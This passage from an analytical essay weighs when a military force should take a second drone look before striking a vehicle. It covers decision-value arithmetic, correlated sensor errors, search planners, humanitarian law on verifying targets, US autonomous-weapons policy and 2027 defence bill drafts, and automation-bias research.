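| 20 | Hold fire | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0 and 3 |
| 30 | Hold fire | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If striking a civilian vehicle counts as a loss of 30, even a report of "military" doesn't justify a strike. About one in 22 vehicles reported as military is civilian, so striking has an expected loss of about 1.4, against 0.95 for holding fire. Since no report would change the decision to hold fire, the look is worth nothing. A report of "military" would justify a strike only if the loss from striking a civilian vehicle were below 21.

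The last column shows that an extra look does not always protect civilians. At a cost of 2 it does, because the force would otherwise have struck on the first picture. At 10 or 20 the force would otherwise have held its fire, so the look adds 3 wrongful strikes per 100 cases, and its only value is that the force can now attack 63 military vehicles.

### Who chooses the number

Someone has to decide how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed launcher, because no experiment can establish the ratio. If the second drone is busy elsewhere, a force that sets the ratio at 2 will strike on the first picture, while one that sets it at 10 will hold its fire. Raising the ratio from 20 to 30 removes the small value that another look still had. If a programmer sets the default to 10 and no commander ever examines it, the programmer has made part of a decision that the force meant to reserve for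 the commander.

Robotics researchers routinely make such choices with little at stake, but a similar choice coded into a reconnaissance drone would be a policy on civilian harm. Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, built a robot that searches buildings for doors and signs and may take a detour to check a doubtful one. They penalised a wrong decision 16 times as heavily as travelling one metre.

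Ordinary language can also obscure the choice. Lowrance and colleagues write that targeting software may produce false detections "or even worse" fail to detect some targets. Taken literally, that gives a false detection a weight below 1 relative to a miss. This ranking is defensible for flags on a screen, since people can still reject a false one, but it would be terrible for strikes. Only the ratio of the two weights matters here, so an officer who doubles the weight of a miss, say because the launcher threatens a nearby unit, halves the relative weight of a wrongful strike without mentioning civilians.

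A value of zero means that a single look cannot improve this decision, though it may improve others. A picture that could never justify a strike might still lead a convoy to take another road, or show that families live in the building. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) makes the general point that if information is more valuable in one decision problem than in another, the first is in effect the second with a further decision added. The look may also reveal that the first drone's 70% figure was wrong, which helps with later vehicles. The law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, whatever value the formula gives. The formula also leaves out harms such as the loss of privacy for people in the street, unless someone adds them.

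### When the second look repeats the first one's mistake

The ninefold jump in the odds depends on the strong assumption that the second drone's mistakes are independent of the first's. The 30 civilian vehicles are the ones that the first drone's software mistook for launchers, perhaps because they are drilling rigs with a mast folded along the roof. If the second drone carries the same software, it may well mislabel a rig the same way, even when viewing it from the other side.

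Suppose the second drone reports "military" for 80% of these civilian vehicles and still for 90% of the military ones. Out of 100 vehicles, it gives that report for 63 military and 24 civilian ones, so the report is right 63 times out of 87. The second look has therefore raised the probability that the vehicle is military by only two points, from 70% to 72%. Staff who treat the two looks as independent will put the probability at 95%.

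At a cost of 10, they will then strike, and they will wrongly strike 24 vehicles per 100 cases, though they expected to wrongly strike only 3. The expected loss is 2.47, compared with 0.70 if nobody had looked. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a free observation can never raise the expected loss of someone who uses it correctly, since that person can always ignore it. Here, correct use would have meant ignoring the report, because 72% is too low for a strike. The loss rose because they treated the report as much stronger evidence than it was.

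Even if nobody ever finds out what the vehicles were, an auditor could check the logs to see whether a unit's second looks keep raising its confidence on average. Under Bayes' rule, the average belief after a look has to equal the belief before it. In the original example, a 66% chance of rising to 95% and a 34% chance of falling to 21% average out at 70%. With the repeated mistake, staff end up at 95% in 87 of 100 cases and at 21% in the other 13, an average of about 86%. A persistent rise therefore means that either the unit's first scores were too low or the looks are weaker evidence than the unit thinks.

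Velez and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in simulation. Their planner learned how much readings from nearby positions tend to repeat each other, and it spread out its looks. A comparison planner treated every reading as independent, so it overvalued looks from almost the same spot. In a simulated building with two signs and two objects that resembled signs, 93% of the objects their planner accepted as signs were real signs, against 54% for the comparison planner. This evidence is limited because each planner had only 20 runs, the planners also differed in other ways, and both did badly in a simpler building with one sign (24% and 20%).

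Asking a second piece of software about the same picture has the same weakness. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their errors overlapped so much that they counted as only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. By a standard approximation, *n* voters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* count as about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. Models from the same family had a correlation of 0.67, so five of them count as about 1.4. More accurate models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the more accurate two language models are, the more often they agree when both are wrong. Neither paper tested military detectors, but those may also share training pictures and designs.

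A second look is valuable if it might expose the particular mistake made in the first. A view from the other side will do if a building blocked the first one. But if the software has no label for drilling rigs, it will probably label the rig a "launcher" again from the new angle, and an analyst who knows what a rig looks like would help more than another aircraft.

### How software chooses a look

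The Agile Condor pod switches on a specialised sensor whenever its wide-area search finds something. Planning algorithms go further by comparing the possible looks.

Many planners pick the look with the greatest expected fall in uncertainty, which they measure as *entropy*. A yes-or-no question at 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, and a settled one has 0. The vehicle at 70% has 0.88 bits. The independent second look would remove 0.46 bits on average, while the look that repeats the first one's mistakes would remove about 0.01. A planner that accounted for how the errors were related would therefore skip the repeat.

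Habibi and Marques (2026), in *Multi-UAV Active Sensing with Information Gain-based Planning and Belief Fusion*, use this rule to map vegetation on farmland. Their software divides a field into cells and gives each a probability of containing plants. At each step it considers seven moves, works out how much each would reduce the entropy of the cells the camera would cover, and chooses the move with the largest reduction. The camera sees more ground from higher up but makes more mistakes, so the best height is often in between. On simulated fields and on maps they made from real drone pictures, the rule reduced uncertainty and mapping errors more than random flight or a back-and-forth sweep.

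Entropy is seriously flawed as a measure for targeting because it takes no account of the decision. The second look removes 0.46 bits whether the penalty for a wrongful strike is 10 or 30, though at 30 the look is worth nothing. Suppose also that launchers come in two equally common models, and that some other look would distinguish the models perfectly but give no evidence of whether the vehicle is a launcher. That look would remove 0.7 bits of uncertainty about the vehicle's label, so an entropy planner would prefer it to the second look, although it could not change the decision to strike. Tuisov proves that ranking by information can be arbitrarily bad in this way. Information and decision value are the same only when the task is to state probabilities under one particular scoring rule.

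If a unit keeps taking looks that cannot change its decisions, its records will show many looks and increasingly precise labels, but no decision that anyone can trace to them. A look can be worth taking even if it returns the expected answer and leaves the decision unchanged, so a reviewer judging whether it was wasted needs to check whether any answer could have changed the decision.

### Planning more than one look ahead

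A planner that considers only the next look can also stop too soon. In the last row of the table, a wrongful strike carries a loss of 30 and a single look is worth nothing. Two independent reports of "military" would raise the odds to 189 to 1, which is enough to justify a strike even with a loss that large. If the force strikes only after two such reports, the expected loss falls from 0.70 to about 0.22, so the two looks together are worth about 0.48.

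The usual framework for such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the planner cannot see the true state of the world (launcher or rig), so it assigns a probability to each possibility. Each action, such as zooming in, yields an observation that may be wrong and a reward or penalty. The planner updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule and looks for the policy with the best total reward over time, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every set of probabilities. Exact solutions are practical only for very small problems, so most planners simulate many possible futures and pick the action that does best on average.

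*Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) applies this to a drone that looks for a helipad by turning and zooming its camera, because flight rules may prevent it from going closer. The planner runs 50,000 simulations before each look. At an altitude of 100 metres, a single wide picture did as well as the planner or better. At 350 metres, where the helipad is tiny in the wide picture, the planner beat every other method in all three simulated towns on a score that rewards finding the right spot in few steps. In one run, the planner was close to choosing the wrong place when a check with five further models found nothing there. Its confidence then fell sharply, and it went on to find the real helipad.

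The largest recent gain comes from a planner that plans only one step ahead but rewards new angles. *SkySearcher* (Vianello, Morilla-Cabello and colleagues, 2026) scores each possible viewpoint by the new ground it covers, the likely hiding places it shows, and the promising places it shows from a new direction, minus a penalty for distance. In 107 simulated searches, the drone found its object 81.3% of the time, against 22.5% for the strongest competitor. Without the reward for new angles, it succeeded 54.2% of the time. The full planner did worst (68%) in a simulated Venice, where alleys and walls block the view much as the building does here. A survey, *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), describes a system that identifies missing evidence and then plans a path to a better viewpoint.

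A military buyer should not treat these numbers as a forecast. Rasul and Yoon tested only in simulation, and Vianello and colleagues added a single real flight over an area of 22 by 20 metres, with a pilot steering to the viewpoints the software chose. Both systems assume that the object does not move. SkySearcher's calculations also treat successive looks as independent, even though the same small model makes the first detection and then checks it. In one run, the model mistook a truck's tyres for a bicycle and corrected the error from closer up. But when a check does not confirm a detection, the software stops looking near that spot, so a wrong check could cause it to miss a real object.

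A planner also needs a rule for stopping. In *A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026), a sonar identification system kept looking unless it was confident, in which case it stopped after two steps. A better rule for the vehicle is to stop when the best remaining plan is worth less than it costs. Relying on confidence alone is risky because a system that is confident in a wrong identification will stop early.

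### One drone and several requests

The collection manager has to compare requests from several units, and the obvious ways of ranking them can fail. Suppose the second drone is free for 30 minutes. The look at the vehicle is worth 0.33 and takes 25 minutes, while a look at a bridge is worth 0.15 and takes 10. The bridge is worth more per minute, but looking at it first leaves only 20 minutes, which is too little for the vehicle, so the manager gains 0.15 instead of 0.33. Tuisov notes that dividing value by cost is a useful shortcut but not always the best policy. When drone time is fixed, the manager has to compare whole schedules.

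Several drones working together can also waste effort by looking at the same place. Habibi and Marques reduce the value of a look in proportion to how much it overlaps with what a neighbouring drone sees. Their drones send each other only the observations made since their last contact, which limits the risk of counting the same picture as evidence twice.

This arithmetic works only if all requests use the same scale. If one unit rates a missed target at 1 and another rates the same miss at 5, the second unit will usually get the drone. Units will quickly learn that higher ratings win. The collection manager or the commander should therefore set the ratings, and the units should supply only the facts.

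### Confident errors that trigger no request

If the first score had been 98% instead of 70%, the second look would have been worth only 0.08. A force that counts diverting a drone as a loss of 0.1 would not send it. That decision is right if the 98% is accurate. But if the vehicle is a rig that the software has confidently mislabelled, following the formula means skipping the second look that could have exposed the error.

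*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen with overhead pictures. The study added simulated cloud, blur and noise to pictures, ran 16 image-recognition models on them, and tested the common safeguard of setting aside the 10% of pictures on which a model is least confident. As the pictures got worse, the benefit of this safeguard fell to zero, and for some models it became negative. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% while the models remained overconfident. Rescaling the confidence scores to fit clean pictures made almost no difference. The models were labelling whole scenes, not vehicles, and real cloud may behave differently, but overconfidence on degraded pictures should worry anyone who relies on a score to trigger a second look. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the error in the scores can vary with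 the type of object, its size and the region, and that it is hard to correct without labelled pictures from the new setting.

Operators notice an oversensitive detector, such as one in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) that raised 2.2 false alarms for every true detection, but they are unlikely to notice when a drone fails to request another look. One sign of this failure is that requests stay level or fall as the weather gets worse. Lehmann and colleagues suggest triggering requests with something other than the model's own confidence, such as how far an image is from those in the training set.

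### Looks that seek only confirmation

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, seven of them were children, and a strike cell in Qatar had made a series of assumptions over eight hours. The Air Force inspector general interviewed 29 people and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported. The Intercept (2021) pointed out that these errors occurred while Zemari Ahmadi, one of the dead, was under aerial surveillance. American forces had hours to look again, but the extra surveillance did not correct their mistake. The full report is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which observations should have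 raised doubts.

The value of information gives a simple test for this failure. Before the look, the person requesting it writes down which result would make the force hold its fire. If no result would, the look can't change the decision, and the formula gives it a value of zero. Such looks appear in the records as requests to "confirm the launcher", with no note of what would count against it. Staff may also explain away images that cast doubt on the target (the crew must have hidden the tubes) while accepting supportive ones without question.

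### Delay that lets the target leave

Lowrance and colleagues stress that some targets may flee, or harm the force, before anyone acts. How much this risk counts against another look depends on what the force would otherwise have done. If there is a 40% chance that the vehicle drives off before the second drone arrives, the look is worth less in both of the following cases. When a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 10, the force would have held its fire anyway, so the possible departure only reduces the value of the look, from 0.33 to about 0.20. When a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 2, the vehicle's departure would lose the force a strike it would have made, and the value falls from 0.47 to about 0.24. Even then, striking at once would be the better choice only if the chance of departure exceeded about 82%.

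So an officer who argues that there is no time for another look is also claiming that the first picture is good enough for a strike, which is false on the figures for a cost of 10. A unit can check how often delay is a problem by recording how long each requested picture takes to arrive and whether the vehicle had gone by then. If the vehicle has often gone, the unit has reason to make looks faster, such as by letting the first drone move its own camera, but the first picture is no more reliable.

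### Deception

The 90% and 10% figures come from tests in which, presumably, nobody was trying to mislead the drone. Lowrance and colleagues expect a capable enemy to hide its equipment and perhaps to feed false inputs to the software. Decoys raise the 10% figure, and if it reaches 80%, the calculation is the same as for the repeated mistake, except that the enemy now chooses where the mistake happens. Concealment lowers the 90% figure. If the second drone recognises only half of the military vehicles, a vehicle it reports as civilian has a 56% chance of being military, while staff who trust the old figures believe the chance is 21%.

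Another look with the same type of sensor helps little, since a decoy that fooled one camera will probably fool the next. Evidence the enemy did not prepare for is more useful, such as readings from a different type of sensor or an analyst's record of what stood at the site a month earlier. Staff may first notice the deception in the collection log, when requests cluster in one corner of the district and occupy all the drones that used to watch the rest of it.

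## When the law and military rules require another look

The law of armed conflict requires a force to verify its targets, whatever number the force chooses to represent how bad a wrongful strike would be. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states.

### What an attacker has to do

Under the basic rule of *distinction*, an attacker may aim at fighters and military objectives, but not at civilian objects or at civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A correct label of "launcher" largely establishes the first condition but may not establish the second, because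 destroying a launcher that has already burnt out brings little advantage.

Article 57 requires *feasible precautions* to verify targets and spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Several other states have adopted similar wording. Much of the argument about second looks is over how far military considerations can excuse skipping one.

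The duty continues after someone has approved the attack. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. In April 1999 a NATO crew released a guided bomb at a railway bridge in Serbia, and a passenger train came onto the bridge at the last moment. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found no case over the first bomb and disagreed about whether the second was reckless, but it recommended no investigation. In the invented case, a late picture of a drilling rig helps only if it reaches someone who can still stop the attack, so sending it to the analyst's queue would not be enough.

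Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one. Article 52 makes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. This clearly covers the building in the example. It covers the vehicle less clearly, because nobody yet knows what the vehicle is or whether its normal purpose is civilian. This gap matters less because the attacker still has to verify what the vehicle is, and Article 50 protects anyone sitting in it.

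The treaty does not define doubt as a percentage. According to an influential but non-binding 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), even slight doubt obliges those who decide on an attack to call for more information and, if need be, order further reconnaissance. Britain declared that it would apply the presumption about people only where *substantial* doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. The two standards are compatible, because a small doubt can be enough to require another look but not enough to forbid an attack afterward. A calibrated confidence of 70% leaves substantial doubt by any ordinary meaning. The 95% that follows a good second look is a harder case, and states have never agreed on a figure.

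### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran are also outside it. These states are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Customary law also governs most fighting against insurgents, to which the protocol usually does not apply. In a 2005 study, the ICRC concluded that the duties to verify targets and to cancel mistaken attacks are customary law in both international and non-international conflicts. The United States criticised the study's method but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions.

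Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* said that customary law did not require presuming people to be civilians in cases of doubt. A revision that month told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This is still looser than the treaty's wording, because an officer could argue that a label with 70% confidence indicates a military objective.

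Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that the army must meet a heavy burden of proof before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, and that if there is doubt, it must first carry out "careful verification."

### The software proposes a look and the commander declines

Suppose the software proposes sending the second drone, the collection manager confirms that it could arrive in eight minutes, and the commander refuses and orders an immediate attack. (The times in this example are invented.) The duty to verify concerns attacks, so the commander would not have breached it by refusing the second drone and holding fire. Here the commander ordered an attack, so the question is whether the software's proposal shows that verification was feasible.

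The argument that it does starts with the word "everything". The commander had doubts, a way to reduce them and someone to carry it out, and the ICRC commentary expects further reconnaissance in that situation. The committee that examined the bridge attack also wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use "available technical means" to identify targets. A proposal that gives an aircraft, a viewing angle and a confirmed arrival time is good evidence that such means were available.

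But another look can be technically possible without being legally feasible. For example, the software may have no data on an air-defence radar that someone switched on a minute ago. The same committee allowed commanders and aircrews "some range of discretion" over which resources to use. If every proposal from the software proved that a look was feasible, an engineer who set it to propose one for every score below 99% would have decided how much verification the law requires. A force that worried about this could buy software that proposes fewer looks, which would be worse for civilians.

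A proposal is still relevant, although these objections show that it cannot be conclusive. It is evidence that the commander knew of the doubt and of a way to reduce it. Whether another look was feasible depends on the facts at the time, which the commander is usually best placed to provide.

Urgency is the strongest reason for a commander to refuse another look. An eight-minute look cannot help if the launcher will fire on a nearby unit in two minutes, but the commander needs some other reason if the vehicle has been parked since dawn. A general complaint about tempo should count for little, because a unit that chooses to process 120 vehicles an hour will always be short of time.

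Even when another look is not feasible, the attack may still be unlawful. The duty to verify a target is separate from the rule on doubt, so a commander who has checked everything that time allowed and still has substantial doubt must normally hold fire. Britain qualified this by declaring that the presumption that a person is a civilian does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. It is unsettled how far that qualification extends when the evidence is a 70% score.

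Risk to forces matters less when the sensor has no crew. Sending a drone to look behind the building risks an aircraft rather than the lives of soldiers on foot. As drones become more common, some verification that used to be too dangerous becomes feasible. But sending a drone can put other people at risk. If sending the second drone would leave a convoy unprotected on a mined road, the commander has a serious reason to refuse.

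It is harder to judge from one case whether a shortage of sensors justified refusing another look. The protocol does not require a state to own a second drone, and a commander who has one may have better uses for it. But if a force sends every spare sensor to find new targets and none to check those it has already found, each refusal may look reasonable even though the force created the shortage itself. The tribunal's committee expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence, so an investigator should examine how the force allocated its sensors over several months as well as where the second drone was at the time.

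A commander's claim that no result would have changed the decision to attack is incompatible with the duty to cancel, because it means that even a clear picture of a drilling rig would have made no difference.

A refusal should therefore go into the log when it is made, with the drone's expected arrival, its current task and the harm that waiting was likely to cause. Whether a wrongful refusal is also a crime depends on further rules about what the commander knew and intended.

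### The software proposes nothing

In the reverse case, the software scores the vehicle at 98% and does not recommend another look. The commander attacks, and the vehicle turns out to be a drilling rig.

Article 57 places this duty on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, whatever their software does. The duty still applies when a drone does not propose collecting more intelligence. Greipl observes in her article for the Lieber Institute that Article 57 is one of the few places where the law of armed conflict evidently presupposes a human decision-maker.

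The commander still has a reasonable defence. The law judges people on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and the ICRC commentary accepts that they cannot have personal knowledge of every target. If the force had tested the software in similar districts and found that it nearly always recommended collecting more intelligence when its label was wrong, relying on it would be much like relying on a good analyst.

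The software may have failed to recommend another look because its score was above the threshold, because it had used up its four looks for the hour, or because no second drone was free. Only a high score gives any reason to think that the vehicle is military, and then only if the scores are reliable in that district. A commander who cannot tell which reason applies should not be reassured by the lack of a recommendation. Other evidence can also require another look. If the operator has watched a family carry shopping into the building, the commander has to address that doubt even if the software does not register it.

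Greipl worries more broadly that these systems influence officers' legal judgments, such as whether someone is a civilian or a fighter, even if the software never formally makes those judgments. She fears that concern for speed and optimisation will replace legal reasoning without anyone noticing. Here, officers would ask whether the software recommended another look instead of whether the vehicle is a military objective. She doubts that giving officers more time to question the output will be enough, and wants safeguards throughout a system's life, starting with the decision to invest in it.

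A practical concern supports her view. If a commander rejects a proposal to collect more intelligence, an investigator can use the record of it against the commander, but software that never makes such proposals leaves no comparable record. If the law covered only the commander's decision, a force could reduce its legal exposure by buying overconfident software. Someone therefore has to examine the software before anyone uses it.

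### Does the software need its own legal review?

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. The protocol does not define "means" or "method", so lawyers disagree about whether the article covers decision-support systems.

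Some argue that software that recommends further intelligence collection needs no legal review, because "means of warfare" are the things a force uses to inflict harm and software that proposes a camera angle injures nobody. If it needed a review, maps, binoculars and radios might too, and few states have a regular procedure for reviewing even weapons. It is also unclear what a review would test, since no rule prohibits recommendations.

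Those who favour review point out that "means or method" must cover more than "weapon", and that a method includes the way a force selects and attacks its targets. A review of the missile alone would miss the problem, because using a classifier instead of an analyst to find the vehicle may greatly change the chance of hitting a drilling rig, even though the missile is the same.

The second position is more persuasive where the output feeds into decisions to attack. Reviewing software that only steadies a camera would be excessive, but a program that labels vehicles as launchers and selects which ones to observe again affects whether commanders can comply with Article 57. Reviewers could ask whether an officer who uses the system as intended can still verify a target. An officer who has thirty seconds and sees a label and a score but no video probably cannot. Retraining the classifier can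 change its errors, so a substantial update would need another review.

A state that rejects this reading of Article 36 must still obey Article 57, and unless it tests the software its officers rely on, it can hardly know whether they can comply. In practice, the dispute is largely about whether the treaty requires that testing and whether lawyers must take part.

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the department can change it without going to Congress. The directive's best-known sentence requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the phrase requires people to be involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why a force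 uses the weapon, but does not require manual control. A person could assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that operates on its own.

The phrase therefore does little to help an officer decide whether to take a second look. Appropriate judgment could mean studying the video of this vehicle, or only having approved the area and the type of target that morning.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before use. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this process for an urgent military need. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of a waiver, giving its reason and expected duration. According to Lawfare, the same section of the act also gives Congress some view of the department's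 legal analysis.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, which is right for software that is separate from any weapon. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a reconnaissance drone even if the drone's labels later lead to a strike. Armed aircraft are a less clear case, because the 2023 edition defines semi-autonomous weapon systems to include those that identify possible targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator selects what to attack. The directive could therefore cover detection software on an armed Reaper but not the same software on an unarmed drone or in an office. Even on the Reaper, semi-autonomous systems generally do not need the senior review.

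Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating these definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had already ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year, as part of a push to adopt AI faster, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, so anyone who relies on the directive should check which edition is in force. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Senator Gallego (2026) was concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

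### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has considered putting some of these requirements into law, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill with detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that:

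- human operators can supervise the systems, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene or shut them down;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the systems keep records of target selection data and logic;
- the Pentagon maintains a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes a provision on human authority over lethal force to Senator Mark Kelly.

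For the vehicle beside the building, the records could be the most useful part, but only if they cover the software that made the recommendation. Records of the weapon alone might begin when the operator selected the target and leave out the 70% score, the rejected proposal and the other vehicles that the software dismissed. Near misses are also useful to record, because when a second look shows that a supposed launcher is a drilling rig, the force learns something about its classifier, and a repository would let other units learn it too.

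The draft's rules on nuclear weapons show how a law can restrict a decision without restricting the advice behind it. They would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association notes that they omit a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed separately. It also notes that enforcement could be difficult because the Pentagon office that would have to test the systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

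The House draft was less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force. The draft applied this requirement to "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it could more easily extend to software that only makes recommendations. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

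Outside Congress, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but saw important gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include robust safeguards in the final bill.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December without announcing which AI provisions had survived, so the June requirements should not yet be treated as agreed. The bill then still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The sections to compare are 1647 and 1653 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on autonomous weapons policy and human oversight of force, and section 1513 of the House draft. The opening titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael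 D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contain related provisions that limit cuts to the Reaper fleet, call for a plan on drone-based reconnaissance formations, and provide for a "test and evaluation repository", which is separate from the Senate's repository of failures and near misses.

### International texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy does extend to recommendations. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. It covers military AI in general, which American officials have said includes decision-support systems and the collection and fusion of surveillance data. One clause calls for training people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and mitigate the risk of automation bias. But the declaration is not binding, and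 training helps only modestly, because even a well-trained operator cannot verify much with thirty seconds and a cropped picture.

The talks in Geneva could eventually produce stronger rules, but for a narrower class of systems. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. In earlier drafts, the expert group described these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. If the new rules keep that description, they will not cover a drone that labels a vehicle and leaves the attack to a commander, even if the commander approves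 every label within seconds.

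## How people respond to a machine's advice

Whether commanders would approve labels within seconds depends on their orders, their workload and how much they trust machines. Much of the writing on military AI assumes that people trust machines too much. Laboratory work since the 1990s partly supports this, but several recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found participants who were reluctant to follow the machine's advice or paid it little attention.

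### Looking where told and nowhere else

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, and an *error of omission* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice even though the advice is right or more reliable than the alternative.

On the invented patrol, an operator commits an error of commission by sending the second drone because the software recommended it, although the first picture shows a drilling mast. The convoy loses its cover, and the analyst receives the label "launcher" with the operator's apparent endorsement. A real launcher stands under netting two streets away, but its score is too low to trigger a message. An operator who used to search every street now waits for messages and misses it, which is an error of omission. After three wasted looks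 in one morning, the operator might develop algorithm aversion and refuse a fourth, which would have shown that another supposed launcher was a family's lorry.

An operator can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is right about 90 vehicles in 100, the operator working alone is right about 75, and their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question, they will disagree about 30 vehicles, and the software will be right about 22 or 23 of those. An operator who always defers will therefore be right about 90 vehicles, compared with 75 for one who never defers, even though only the operator who defers makes errors of commission. If the software were right about only 60 vehicles in 100, the operator would be right in two-thirds of the disagreements, and always deferring would reduce accuracy.

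*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the system is for the task at hand. If the only choices were to defer or overrule, it would mean deferring to the 90% system and overruling the 60% one. A drone operator can often do better by treating the disagreement as a reason to look again.

### Silent computers and wrong ones

Later work often cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges while doing other things. Some had a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was, but it sometimes failed to announce an event and sometimes recommended the wrong action.

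Students using the computer caught about 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students working without it caught 97% of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though their gauges contradicted it. The participants were students in a simple simulation, so the percentages don't carry over to trained crews. But the comparison is unusually well controlled, because both groups faced the same events and had the same reliable gauges. A drone operator who doubts a label has no equally reliable source to check it against.

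In 2012 Kate Goddard and two colleagues reviewed 74 studies, many of them from medicine. When they pooled comparable experiments, they found that wrong advice from a decision-support system raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. This effect is much smaller than the one seen in the students, and it was measured in clinicians who mostly had time to think.

In a 2016 review of 40 studies, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera questioned the common view that automation bias arises only when people juggle several tasks. They found it in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis, where checking the machine's answer takes a lot of effort. This is a concern for people identifying half-hidden vehicles, a task much more like diagnosis than reading a gauge.

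Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that the review also found that people made significantly more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A force may still be better off with more accurate software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector is wrong 10 times in 100 and the operator catches half of its errors, so 5 get through. An improved detector is wrong only 4 times, but the operator has grown used to its being right and catches only 1, so 3 get through. However, a commander who still counts on the operator to catch half the errors will expect too few to get through.

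### Two friendly aircraft and an airliner

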